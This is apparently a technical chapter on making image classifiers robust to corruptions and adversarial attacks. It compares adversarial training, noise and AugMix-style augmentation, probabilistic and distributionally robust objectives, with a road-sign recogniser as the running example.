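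The number of steps should rise with the bound. A common recipe for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 uses ten steps of 2/255 each. Together, these can move a pixel by up to 20 brightness levels, enough to cross the whole 16-level range that the bound allows. ImageNet training often uses fewer steps to save computation. For example, *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022) used two steps in training at 4/255 and 40 in testing.

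Training with too few attack steps can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to resist the one-step attack used in training but remains vulnerable to longer attacks. The warning sign is high accuracy against a one-step attack but a collapse in accuracy under PGD. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* reports a milder warning sign. After one-step training, its largest network did worse under Auto-PGD than its medium-sized one, and two-step training put the largest ahead again. Engineers should therefore run a multi-step attack on held-out images throughout training. This will also reveal robust overfitting, where robust accuracy on new images falls while the training loss keeps improving.

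When the bound is too large, clean accuracy drops well below that of the same network after ordinary training, and accuracy starts to fall on corruptions where smaller bounds had improved it, such as frost and defocus blur. Accuracy on fog and contrast falls first, though the drop may not show in an average over 15 corruptions. At the L2 bound of 0.5, Kireev and colleagues' network was almost five points better than an ordinary one on average but 27 points worse in fog.

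## Training on altered and more varied data and what it does against attacks

Data augmentation takes less compute than adversarial training and usually prepares a network better for corrupted inputs. On ImageNet, the best combinations of augmentations raise a ResNet-50's accuracy on corrupted photographs from about 38% to 60%, while lowering its accuracy on clean ones by less than a point. Augmentation alone gives almost no protection against a standard attack, but it adds several points of robust accuracy when used in adversarial training.

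### Training on Gaussian noise

The simplest augmentation adds Gaussian noise to each training image and keeps the original label. Training then minimises an average over the noise:

min over θ of E over (x, y) and δ from N(0, σ²) [ L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Adversarial training has a maximum over δ where this formula has an average, which makes a large difference. For small changes, the two kinds of training add these amounts to the clean loss:

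noise: (σ²/2) · Σ ∂²L/∂xᵢ²  attack: ε · Σ |∂L/∂xᵢ|

*Robustness Enhancement in Neural Networks with Alpha-Stable Training Noise* (Yuan, Li and Kuruoğlu, 2023) reviews several proofs from the 1990s that training with added noise is roughly equivalent to penalising a network's sensitivity to its input. The gradient drops out of the noise term because noise raises and lowers each pixel equally often. Only the curvature remains, and it is largest where the network's answers change sharply. Noise training therefore smooths the network, but it only indirectly reduces the slopes that an attacker follows.

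Noise training was thought to be a poor defence against other corruptions, partly because Ford and colleagues had found only small gains on ImageNet. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, found that the gains depend heavily on how the training is done. They started from a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, added noise to only half of each batch, and tested a range of strengths. The best σ was about 0.5 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale, strong enough to push a mid-grey pixel past black or white almost a third of the time. Accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 49.4%, while clean accuracy fell by only 0.2 points.

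Part of this gain comes from the three noise corruptions in the test, which closely resemble the training noise. On the non-noise corruptions, accuracy rose from 42.3% to 47.1%. Varying σ from image to image gave a similar overall score but only 45.2% on the non-noise corruptions, so a single well-chosen σ was better. Rusak and colleagues also repeated the experiment on the type of network that Ford and colleagues had used. With σ at 0.4, their recipe gained about eight points and the earlier one about four.

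### A generator that looks for the most damaging noise

Gaussian noise is convenient for training, but noise from another distribution might be more harmful and so more useful. Rusak and colleagues trained a small second network, the generator, to find such a distribution. The generator transforms Gaussian noise, and its output is scaled to a fixed L2 length. It processes each pixel separately and does not take the photograph as input, so it can control only the distribution of the noise. PGD, by contrast, computes a separate change for each image.

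The generator's noise could be much smaller than Gaussian noise and still make the ordinary ResNet-50 fail, with a median L2 length of about 16 compared with 39.0. The researchers then trained the two networks in turn, the generator to raise the classifier's loss and the classifier to lower it. Half of each batch was clean, 30% carried noise from the current generator, and 20% carried noise from earlier generators so that the classifier stayed robust to them. They also regularly replaced the generator with a new one, in case the old one had settled on a single kind of noise.

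The table compares the results on ImageNet-C with those of AugMix and of a ResNet-50 trained on attacks. All figures are percentages of images classified correctly.

| Corruption | Ordinary | Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | Learned noise | AugMix | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 29 | 58 | 65 | 41 | 21 |
| Frosted-glass blur | 27 | 38 | 37 | 35 | 31 |
| Motion blur | 39 | 43 | 43 | 54 | 30 |
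| Fog | 46 | 44 | 44 | 47 | 6 |
| Contrast | 39 | 39 | 43 | 51 | 8 |
| JPEG compression | 53 | 62 | 62 | 60 | 56 |
| Average over all 15 | 39.2 | 49.4 | 51.1 | 48.3 | 29.1 |
| Average without noise | 42.3 | 47.1 | 47.7 | 50.4 | 32.0 |

Learned noise had the best overall average, but its lead over AugMix came entirely from the noise corruptions. On blur, weather and digital faults, it was only 0.6 points better than well-tuned Gaussian noise, which hardly justifies the extra training. A version whose noise could be correlated between neighbouring pixels did better on images corrupted with snow. Combined with training on images repainted in the style of artworks, it reached 52.6% accuracy overall and 50.6% without the noise corruptions, though accuracy on clean images fell by two points.

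### How AugMix works

AugMix creates variety by combining simple operations such as rotating, shearing and reducing the number of colour levels. Long chains of these operations can make a picture unrecognisable, so AugMix blends several short chains with the original. As Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, describe it, the procedure for each training image is:

1. Choose three operations at random, with random strengths, and apply the first one, the first two or all three.
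2. Repeat this twice more from the original image, which gives three altered pictures.
3. Draw three random weights that add up to one, and average the pictures pixel by pixel using those weights.
4. Draw another random weight, m, and blend m parts of the original with 1 − m parts of the average.
5. Repeat the whole procedure to produce a second blended picture.
6. Run the original and both blends through the network, and update the parameters using the loss below.

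L(p₀, y) + λ · ⅓ [ KL(p₀ ‖ M) + KL(p₁ ‖ M) + KL(p₂ ‖ M) ]

Here p₀, p₁ and p₂ are the network's probabilities for the original and the two blends, and M is their average. The first term is the ordinary loss on the original. The second, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the three predictions are identical and grows as they differ more. AugMix sets λ to 12, according to *How to augment your ViTs?* (2021).

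Suppose there are two labels, and the network gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 on the original, 0.8 on one blend and 0.4 on the other. The ordinary loss is 0.11. The average probability is 0.7 and the divergence is 0.11, which becomes 1.34 when multiplied by 12. Nearly all the loss therefore comes from the inconsistency between the three predictions.

Each part of AugMix reduced errors on CIFAR-10-C. An ordinary network had an error rate of 26.9%. Single random chains reduced it to 17.0%, blending reduced it to 13.1%, and adding the consistency term reduced it to 11.2%. AugMix also narrowed the typical gap between confidence and accuracy on corrupted images from 23.0 to 8.5 percentage points, averaged over four networks.

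Hendrycks and colleagues left out operations that matched the test corruptions, such as changes in contrast and brightness. The separation is not perfect, because reducing the number of colour levels looks much like JPEG compression, as Rusak and colleagues point out.

### DeepAugment, PRIME and newer methods

*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) introduced DeepAugment, which creates distortions that would be hard to write down as rules. It passes each photograph through a network that outputs another picture, such as one built to sharpen images, while randomly damaging that network, for example by setting some weights to zero, reversing their signs or transposing them. The resulting picture still shows the same object but with strange textures and colours. Training uses the distorted pictures alongside the clean ones.

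*PRIME* (Modas, Rade and colleagues, 2021) returns to simple operations but chooses them more systematically. It uses random filters, smooth random displacements and random colour changes. Within each family, it draws from the most varied distribution with a given strength and smoothness, then blends the results much as AugMix does. In a test on 100 ImageNet classes, the colour changes alone raised accuracy under noise from 27.3% to 67.4%, although the training images contained no added noise. Blending pictures with abruptly altered colours can produce speckles that look like noise.

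Modas and colleagues compared the methods on the full ImageNet-C with a ResNet-50:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Corruption accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1 | 38.1 |
| AugMix | 77.5 | 48.3 |
| DeepAugment | 76.7 | 52.6 |
| PRIME | 77.0 | 55.0 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8 | 58.1 |
| DeepAugment and PRIME | 75.5 | 59.9 |

More recently, Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, mixed original images with images generated by a diffusion model. They repainted some images of both kinds in the style of random paintings and applied TrivialAugment, which makes one random alteration to each image. Repainting replaces an image's texture but keeps its shapes, so the network cannot rely on texture, including the unrealistic textures that generators sometimes produce.

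The next table gives their accuracy in percent. CIFAR-10-C-bar contains corruptions chosen to differ from the standard 15. TinyImageNet is a set of small pictures from 200 ImageNet classes. NoisyMix, the previous leader, combines AugMix with noise and blends of different training images.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10-C-bar | TinyImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.6 | 71.6 | 70.5 | 24.7 |
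| AugMix | 95.8 | 86.6 | 82.5 | 36.1 |
| AugMix and DeepAugment | 95.4 | 88.7 | 83.8 | 36.3 |
| NoisyMix, long training | 96.9 | 92.8 | – | 41.3 |
| Siedel and colleagues, long training | 97.0 | 93.5 | 88.4 | 50.2 |

The lead over NoisyMix is under one point on CIFAR-10 but almost nine on TinyImageNet. Generated pictures contributed little of the improvement on small images. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, repainting and TrivialAugment together raised corruption accuracy from 48.8% to 70.1%. Generated pictures added another 1.5 points there and 3.6 points on TinyImageNet.

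Other methods change the network during training and can be combined with augmentation. In *Suppress and Diversify*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) look for filters in the first layers whose output changes little when an image is corrupted. Early in training, they keep the steadier half and replace the rest with flipped or rearranged copies. Adding this method to AugMix lowered the mean corruption error on ImageNet-C from 72.8% to 68.1% but reduced clean accuracy by 1.3 points. On the less familiar corruptions of ImageNet-C-bar, the error rose slightly, from 74.8% to 75.4%.

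### What web-scale pre-training adds

Training on hundreds of millions of web images exposes a network to much real variation, including bad lighting, blur and compression. In 2019, Qizhe Xie and colleagues trained a very large network, Noisy Student, on ImageNet and 300 million unlabelled web images. Its mean corruption error on ImageNet-C was 28.3%, compared with 76.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50. In 2023, Maxime Oquab and colleagues reported 28.2% for DINOv2, which learned from 142 million unlabelled images, and 45.3% for a large open version of CLIP, a model trained to match web images with their captions. These networks also differ in size and training method, so the web data does not account for the whole improvement.

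Training on altered and more varied data does not make a network resistant to attack. Noisy Student's accuracy was 4.4% under ten steps of PGD with a perturbation bound of 16/255, four times the usual bound for ImageNet. In 2024, Christian Schlarmann and colleagues attacked CLIP at only 2/255, half the usual bound, and its accuracy fell to about zero. A large pre-trained model can therefore be among the worst under attack even if it is among the best available at handling fog.

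More data helps mainly when it contains the right kind of variation. Hendrycks and colleagues tested networks on paintings, toys and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Pre-training on about ten times as much labelled data reduced the error rate only from 63.9% to 62.8%, whereas DeepAugment with AugMix reduced it to 53.2%. Pre-training on a billion Instagram pictures did help, but Instagram contains many such renditions.

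For some other changes, pre-training is the better choice. *ImageNet-D* (2024) tested networks on images of objects generated by a diffusion model. Pre-training on a large dataset helped, but AugMix and DeepAugment did no better than ordinary training, and sometimes worse, despite their gains on ImageNet-C.

Pre-training and augmentation can be combined. Siedel and colleagues took a vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet and adapted it to TinyImageNet, where it scored 54.6% on corrupted images. Adding their augmentation raised this to 62.0% and slightly improved accuracy on clean images. The starting score was high partly because TinyImageNet's pictures come from ImageNet.

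### What augmentation does against attacks

Some studies report that augmentation improves resistance to attack, but they used very weak attacks. Rusak and colleagues tested their networks with an L-infinity bound of 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness level and a sixteenth of the usual ImageNet bound. Rounding the pixels to whole levels, as an ordinary image file does, would erase changes this small. Under this attack, accuracy was 18.1% for the ordinary network, 28.1% after training on Gaussian noise, 28.6% after training on learned noise and 58.5% after adversarial training. They ran the test only to check that noise training had not made the network easier to attack, and it supports no stronger conclusion.

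These gains are far too small to give useful protection. The median length of Gaussian noise needed to cause an error rose from 39.0 to 74.8 with Gaussian training and to 136.7 with learned noise. Fawzi and colleagues' square-root rule estimates the distance to the nearest error by dividing this length by the square root of the number of values in an image, which is 388 for this network's 150,528 values. By that rule, the nearest error would move from an L2 distance of about 0.10 to 0.19 with Gaussian training or 0.35 with learned noise. Results under an L2 attack suggest that it moved less, because accuracy at a bound of 0.12 rose only from 41.1% to 49.0% with Gaussian training and 50.1% with learned noise. Even a distance of 0.35 would be of little use, because the usual L-infinity bound of 4/255 allows changes with an L2 length of up to 6.1.

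Stronger attacks remove the gains. Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, compared several augmentations on CIFAR-10 using PGD. PixMix blends training pictures with fractals and other patterns, and StyleAug repaints them in random styles. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Training | Corrupted images | L2 attack | L-infinity attack |
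|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.5 | 22.3 | 1.5 |
| AugMix | 84.8 | 29.3 | 0.4 |
| PixMix | 89.4 | 34.8 | 0.5 |
| DeepAugment | 68.1 | 8.9 | 0.0 |
| StyleAug | 69.5 | 8.9 | 0.0 |

PixMix raised accuracy by 20 points on corrupted images and by 12 under the L2 attack, but accuracy under the L-infinity attack was close to zero. The L2 gains may be overstated because they were measured with PGD, which is a weaker attack than AutoAttack. On ImageNet, no augmentation raised accuracy under the L2 attack by as much as one point. In *PRBench*, the network trained with uniform noise withstood 99% of small random changes but scored zero under AutoAttack.

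Yoo and Yoon prove that an augmentation makes a network more stable if it can produce every possible image within some distance of the original. They also measure how often each augmentation produces images close to the original, and find that those that do so more often tend to improve robustness more.

AugMix's blends stay close to the original image, but they cover only a small fraction of the nearby images. AugMix draws roughly a dozen random numbers for each blend, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an attacker can choose a direction that the blends don't cover. Gaussian noise covers every direction, but it almost never produces the aligned change that an attacker would choose.

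### Robust overfitting

Augmentation is much more useful against attacks when the training also includes attacks. Adversarial training is prone to robust overfitting, in which robustness on new images declines late in training. Ordinary training largely avoids such a decline. It typically begins soon after the first cut in the learning rate, which controls the size of each parameter update. Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter documented the problem in 2020 and found that stopping training at the best point matched the gains from most refinements to adversarial training published until then.

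A likely reason is that adversarial training needs more data. The network has to give the right label throughout the region around each training image, and with only 50,000 images it can learn the peculiarities of those regions without learning to resist attacks on new images. More varied data should help, but initial attempts at stronger augmentation did no better than stopping training early.

Sylvestre-Alvise Rebuffi and colleagues made augmentation work in 2021 by combining it with weight averaging. This technique keeps a second copy of the parameters, θ̄, and updates it after every training step:

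θ̄ ← τ · θ̄ + (1 − τ) · θ

With τ at 0.999, the copy that goes into use is roughly an average over the last thousand steps. Averaging works best when the recent versions of the network are about equally robust but make different mistakes. Robust overfitting makes averaging less effective because each new version is less robust than the one before. Augmentation slows this decline, which leaves more good versions to average.

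The most effective augmentation was CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training picture into another and mixes the two labels in proportion to their areas. The attack then starts from the combined picture. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, the method reached 60.07% robust accuracy without extra data. This was 2.93 points above the previous best, and the gain holds under AutoAttack.

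Generated images address the shortage of data more directly. A diffusion model trained on the same 50,000 pictures can produce millions of new labelled ones, so the network rarely sees any picture often enough to memorise it. In 2023, Zekai Wang and colleagues used a newer diffusion model and reached 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack, 4.58 points above the previous best without outside data. Siedel and colleagues note that all the leading networks in RobustBench's attack rankings now use generated images, while the leading networks in its corruption rankings relied only on rule-based augmentation.

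Defending against attacks and defending against corruption may also require different generated pictures. Wang and colleagues found that more realistic pictures gave higher robust accuracy. They measured realism by the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures and is lower when they are more alike. For corruption, Siedel and colleagues found that repainting generated CIFAR-100 pictures improved accuracy even though it raised this distance from 3.3 to about 13. They did not test repainted pictures in adversarial training, so it is unknown whether they would help there.

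### Choosing an augmentation

An augmentation must not change the correct label, and general-purpose recipes can break this rule on road signs. Mirroring turns "keep left" into "keep right", large rotations change the meaning of arrows, and strong colour changes can remove the difference between a red sign and a blue one. The engineers should look at a few hundred signs altered at full strength before training. Hendrycks and colleagues give a similar warning in the AugMix paper, using the example of a colour change that makes one bird species look like another.

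If the only concern is corruption, a pre-trained network with AugMix or PRIME is a sensible start. In Modas and colleagues' test, PRIME took 1.27 times as long as ordinary training. Training with AugMix's consistency term takes longer because each step processes three pictures, and repainting multiplied training time by about 2.7 in Siedel and colleagues' tests. All of these are much faster than ten-step adversarial training. When computing the alterations during training is too slow, PRIME can prepare them in advance. Training on four altered copies of each CIFAR-10 image gave 88.8% accuracy on corrupted images, compared with 89.3% when PRIME generated new alterations throughout training.

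The strength of any added noise has to be tuned for the data and the training recipe. A σ of 0.5 worked on ImageNet with half of each batch clean, but Ford and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, trained with σ up to 0.4, did worse than an ordinary one. If the camera produces occasional bursts of very bright or dark pixels, noise with more extreme values may be better than Gaussian noise. Yuan and colleagues found that it prepared small networks better for such bursts and generally did no harm on clean data.

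Several results suggest a bad choice:

- **Clean accuracy falls while corruption accuracy stops rising.** The alterations are too strong. In PRIME's tests, both declined slightly beyond the best strength.
- **The gain is limited to one family of corruption.** Training noise that helps only with noise has not prepared the network for blur or weather.
- **Adding a method makes the result worse.** Applying AugMix on top of Mixup, which blends pairs of training images, raised the CIFAR-10-C error from 11.2% to 13.3%. Adding Mixup and CutMix to Siedel and colleagues' method also lowered corruption accuracy, even though CutMix is valuable in adversarial training.
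- **Accuracy rises under a weak attack but stays near zero under AutoAttack.** The network needs adversarial training, and more augmentation will not replace it.

The engineers should check for robust overfitting on held-out signs using both the current and the averaged parameters. If robust accuracy peaks early and then falls for both, the training needs more varied images or an earlier stop. If robust accuracy is still rising at the end, the stronger augmentation may need longer training. The held-out signs must be real photographs that the image generator was not trained on, or they will resemble the generated training images and the measured accuracy will be too high.

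## Training for attacks and corruptions together

A network trained on attacks still performs poorly in fog, and one trained with data augmentation is still vulnerable to attacks. A single training run can address both problems, but the resulting network usually handles each one somewhat worse than a network trained for that problem alone. How much worse depends on which changes to the input the training covers and how much weight it gives to the rare, harmful ones.

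### One objective with two choices

Most of the training methods described so far fit one formula:

min over θ of E over (x, y) [ A over c in S of L(θ, c(x), y) ]

S is the set of changes that training allows, and A is the rule that combines their losses into one number. The formula describes noise training when S is Gaussian noise and A is the average. It becomes the min-max objective of adversarial training when S contains every change inside a norm bound and A is the maximum.

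Suppose S contains only four changes to a picture of a stop sign. The table gives the losses of three imaginary networks and combines them in three ways.

| Network | Noise | Blur | Fog | Attack | Average | Average of worst two | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.2 | 0.90 | 1.70 | 3.2 |
| B | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.35 | 1.40 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.05 | 1.30 | 1.6 |

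Each rule ranks a different network first. A has the best average, although it gives the correct label a probability of only 4% under attack. B has the best worst case, but its probability for the correct label is never above 27%. C is best on the two worst changes together. The choice of S matters as much as the choice of rule, because A would rank first under all three rules if S left out the attack.

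The attack makes up a quarter of the average here, far more than in real noise training, where random draws almost never produce it.

### Training against several kinds of attack

*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) compares two ways to train a network against attackers who can use more than one kind of change. Both make an adversarial example of each kind for every training image. The "avg" strategy trains on all of these examples, while the "max" strategy trains only on the one with the highest loss.

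On CIFAR-10, they paired L-infinity attacks of up to 4/255 with each of two other kinds of attack. L1 attacks limit the sum of all the changes, in this case to the amount needed to turn about eight values from 0 to 1. The other kind rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to three pixels. The table shows the percentage of images still classified correctly under both attacks in a pair.

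| Training | L-infinity and L1 | L-infinity and rotation |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity attacks only | 16.4 | 8.7 |
| The other attack only | 53.1 | 0.0 |
| Avg | 59.4 | 65.2 |
| Max | 61.1 | 65.7 |
| Limit set by the specialised networks | 66.2 | 71.0 |

The last row gives the lower of the two scores that specialised networks reached on the attacks they were trained against. Joint training scored about five points lower than that in both cases. Across all their experiments, Tramèr and Boneh report that joint training usually added 5 to 10 points of error.

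This is partly because different attacks damage different information. Suppose one strong feature equals +1 or −1 and usually matches the label, while 10,000 noisy weak features each average +0.03 or −0.03, depending on the label. An L-infinity attack of 0.06 can reverse the average of every weak feature but hardly affects the strong one. An L1 attack that can change the features by a total of 2 can flip the strong feature, but reversing the weak ones would take a total of 600. A network that relies on the strong feature is vulnerable to the L1 attack, and one that relies on the weak features is vulnerable to the L-infinity attack. Tramèr and Boneh proved that in this model no classifier can have an average error below one half across the two attacks. The conflict is less extreme on real images, as the CIFAR-10 results show.

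Joint training can also produce gradient masking. When Tramèr and Boneh trained a network on L-infinity, L1 and L2 attacks together on MNIST, it learned to threshold the input pixels. This stopped L-infinity attacks and hid the gradients that the L1 and L2 attacks needed, so those attacks failed during training and the loss looked low. Attacks that use no gradients still cut accuracy to about half.

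An attacker can also mix two kinds of change in one image. Combining a smaller rotation with a smaller L-infinity change reduced the max-trained CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0%. Mixing L-infinity and L1 changes reduced accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%. The sign recogniser faces a similar problem when someone attacks a foggy image, so its training should include combined changes as well as each kind alone.

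The compute needed for both strategies grows in proportion to the number of attack types. By Bartoldson and colleagues' count, a training round with one ten-step attack takes about nine times as much compute as an ordinary round, so a round with two such attacks would take roughly 17 times as much. *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (2020) reduces this compute with stochastic adversarial training, which covers all the attack types over the course of training without using them all at once.

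Another approach is to make the network similarly robust to every attack used in training. Ibrahim et al. (2023), in *Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness*, add a training term that encourages this. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under a group of attacks rose from 16.9% with the best earlier method to 23.5%, which is still low.

### Resisting most changes

Probabilistically robust learning chooses a rule between the average and the maximum. Robey and colleagues set a tolerance ρ, such as 1%, and try to lower the loss level that only a share ρ of random changes exceeds. That level is hard to minimise directly, so they minimise an upper bound on it, the average loss over the worst share ρ of changes. Finance uses the same quantity, called conditional value at risk, to measure large losses:

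min over α of α + (1/ρ) · E over δ [ max( L(θ, x + δ, y) − α, 0 ) ]

For network A in the earlier table, with ρ at one half, the best α is 0.2. The formula then gives 0.2 + 2 × 0.75 = 1.70, the average of the worst two losses. Training on each image works as follows:

1. Draw 20 random changes within the norm bound and compute the loss for each.
2. Adjust α until about a share ρ of the losses is above it, drawing new changes at each adjustment.
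3. Update the network to reduce the losses above α, and ignore the others.

Robey and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255. The fourth column gives the percentage of images that the network classified correctly under at least 99% of random changes.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Average under random changes | Right on 99% of changes | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4 | 91.3 | 79.2 | 1.3 |
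| With random changes | 94.2 | 91.2 | 79.2 | 1.1 |
| Probabilistically robust | 93.8 | 93.8 | 88.6 | 0.7 |
| On PGD attacks | 84.4 | 84.2 | 82.3 | 47.1 |

The method gave the best results under random changes and cost less than a point of clean accuracy, but it provided no protection against attack. Geometry explains both results. For changes drawn evenly from an L2 ball of radius ε in d dimensions, a flat boundary has to be only about

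ε · Φ⁻¹(1 − ρ) / √d

from the image to leave a share 1 − ρ of the changes harmless. With ε at 0.5, ρ at 1% and the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, that distance is 0.021. Withstanding every change requires a distance of 0.5. For two classes with Gaussian inputs, Robey and colleagues proved that the cost in accuracy shrinks towards zero as the number of dimensions grows, for any tolerance above zero. At a tolerance of exactly zero, the cost does not shrink.

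Lowering ρ made Robey and colleagues' networks more resistant to attack and less accurate on clean images. However, larger values often gave better results under random changes, possibly because training was unstable at small ones. With 20 draws, the worst 1% is a fifth of one draw, so a low ρ needs many more samples. Robey and colleagues say the method needs considerably less computation than adversarial training, but even 20 draws require 20 altered copies of every image at each update, and more draws would reduce that advantage.

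*PRBench* (Zhang et al., 2025) suggests that adversarial training prepares networks better for large random changes. With initial errors counted as failures, the network trained with uniform noise got 93% right under changes of up to 0.03, compared with 84% for the PGD-trained network. Under changes of up to 0.12, the figures were 66% and 80%. The sign recogniser's sensor-noise target is 8/255, or about 0.03, so on that target alone, training with uniform noise is the better choice.

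### Guarding against the worst nearby distribution

Distributionally robust optimisation looks for the worst distribution of inputs instead of the worst change to each image:

min over θ of max over Q within r of P of E over (x, y) from Q [ L(θ, x, y) ]

P is the distribution of the training data, and the distributions within distance r of it form the ambiguity set. The distance is usually the Wasserstein distance, which in its simplest version is the average distance examples have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Severe fog moves a CIFAR-10 image by an L2 distance of about 10, so putting 1% of the images in severe fog moves the distribution by about 0.1. For the ambiguity set to include the distribution with every image in severe fog, r would have to be about 10, which would also allow changes that turn one object into another.

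Adversarial training applies the same limit on movement to every image, whereas a distributional adversary can move vulnerable images further than others. Suppose two images have loss gradients of length 1 and 3, and each can move by at most 0.1. Moving both by 0.1 raises the average loss by about 0.20. If the limit instead applies to the root-mean-square movement, the adversary can move the first image by 0.045 and the second by 0.134, which raises the average loss by about 0.22.

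This flexibility can help with attacks not used in training. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) write in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* that the method generalises better to new adversarial examples than standard adversarial training does. It still suffers from robust overfitting, because it does not account for the error caused by a limited sample of training data.

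In *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training* (2021), Yi and colleagues proved an upper limit on error that holds only for distributions within a given Wasserstein distance of the training distribution. Data from a foggy week would fall far outside the distances that adversarial training normally covers.

### Adding distributional robustness to augmentation

Augmentation and distributionally robust optimisation can work together, since one changes the training data and the other changes the loss. Hu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, apply Mixup or a related method first, then add a penalty on the gradient of the loss:

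average loss + r · ( average of ‖∇L‖^q )^(1/q)

For small r, this approximates the worst-case loss over nearby distributions without searching for the worst one. When q = 1 and the right norm is used, the penalty matches the one that adversarial training adds for small changes.

The penalty mainly improved calibration, meaning that the network's confidence was closer to its accuracy. On CIFAR-10-C, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 20.8 percentage points with NoisyMix, compared with 17.6 with ordinary training. The penalty reduced the gap to 7.8 points and changed corruption accuracy by a quarter of a point. Across three augmentations and two datasets, corruption accuracy never changed by more than 1.5 points. The results for corrupted images do not measure resistance to attack.

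### Which methods to combine

*Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues, 2026) gives a broader version of the common objective, in which the starting data is a separate choice. It describes a training method by its reference distribution, ambiguity set and disambiguation principle. The reference distribution is the training data after any augmentation. The ambiguity set contains the nearby distributions used in training, and the disambiguation principle determines whether the model is trained for the worst or the best of them. Training for the best case is useful when the data contains errors that the method should discount.

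Some combinations of training methods do no more than one method alone. For a linear model with squared error, Hanselle and colleagues proved that Mixup followed by Gaussian noise gives the same solution as stronger noise alone. Noise combined with label smoothing, which makes the target labels less certain, gives solutions that neither method can produce separately. The results for Mixup do not hold for every model or loss, so researchers have to find useful combinations for neural networks by experiment.

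They therefore put all the methods into one training program and searched over how strongly to apply each one. On CIFAR-10-C at severity three, an ordinary ResNet-18 had an error rate of 25.1%. The next table shows how the data used to choose the settings affected the final error rate.

| Images used to choose the settings | Selected single method | Selected combination |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 24.4 | 24.0 |
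| Corruptions from other families | 16.7 | 14.8 |
| Corruptions from the tested family | 14.0 | 12.2 |

Choosing a method by its performance on clean images lost most of the possible gain. The chosen method had an error rate of 24.4%, whereas Wasserstein distributionally robust optimisation would have had 19.5%, even with its own settings chosen on clean images. The middle row is the most realistic guide for engineers, because it gives results on a family of corruptions that was not used to make the choice. Combining three methods gave the lowest error, and larger combinations did no better.

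The strongest single method against corruption was the Wasserstein method, which Hanselle and colleagues implemented by moving each input with projected gradient steps. This is very close to adversarial training with a tuned bound, so the result agrees with Kireev and colleagues' finding that training on small attacks helps with many corruptions. However, the settings that work best against corruption may be too weak to defend against a standard attack.

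### Attacks in unfamiliar conditions

Methods that prepare a network for new conditions do not by themselves protect it from attacks under those conditions. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Out-of-distribution Generalization Models*, Zou and Liu (2023) tested such methods on five datasets, each divided into several environments. They trained on all but one environment and attacked images from the one left out. RotatedMNIST varies the angle of handwritten digits, and ColoredMNIST varies how an added colour relates to the label. VLCS combines four photograph collections, while PACS and OfficeHome mix photographs with drawings and other styles.

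The attacks used 20 steps of PGD, with an L-infinity bound of 0.1 for the digits and 4/255 for the other images. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training | RotatedMNIST | ColoredMNIST | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.6 | 5.8 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| CDANN | 0.9 | 8.2 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 2.7 |
| Adversarial, all training environments | 93.4 | 51.6 | 42.6 | 48.1 | 30.2 | 53.2 |
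| RDANN | 93.5 | 51.1 | 44.9 | 48.1 | 28.6 | 53.3 |

CDANN, which tries to make a network's features similar across environments, had the best average of the existing methods that Zou and Liu tested on all five datasets. Their own method, RDANN, combines adversarial training with a term that reduces differences between environments in the loss under attack. RDANN did about as well as plain adversarial training on the pooled data, so most of its gain came from training on attacks. AutoAttack lowered the scores of both methods by about one point or less.

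The purpose of the training perturbations matters too. In *On the Connection Between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Xin et al. (2023) used perturbations specific to each environment to remove features that vary between environments, which improved accuracy in new environments. When Zou and Liu attacked MAT and LDAT, two other methods that use adversarial perturbations to prepare for new environments, neither scored above 0.8% on VLCS, PACS or OfficeHome.

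RDANN was also less resistant at the edge of the conditions seen in training. On RotatedMNIST, it scored 95.6% when the test digits were at 45 degrees, with training angles on both sides, but 90.8% at 0 degrees and 89.0% at 75 degrees, the two ends of the range. This is a reason to train the sign recogniser on the heaviest expected fog as well as moderate fog.

Adding clean images to adversarial training recovers a little accuracy on ordinary corruptions. *Generalist++* (2025) compared attack-only training with a mixture of clean and L-infinity training. The mixture raised a wide network's accuracy from 74.8% to 76.3% on CIFAR-10-C and from 42.1% to 46.4% on CIFAR-100-C. A smaller ResNet-18 gained one point on CIFAR-100-C and nothing on CIFAR-10-C. Augmentation produces much larger gains. NoisyMix scored 71.6% on CIFAR-100-C in Hu and colleagues' tests, though on a different network.

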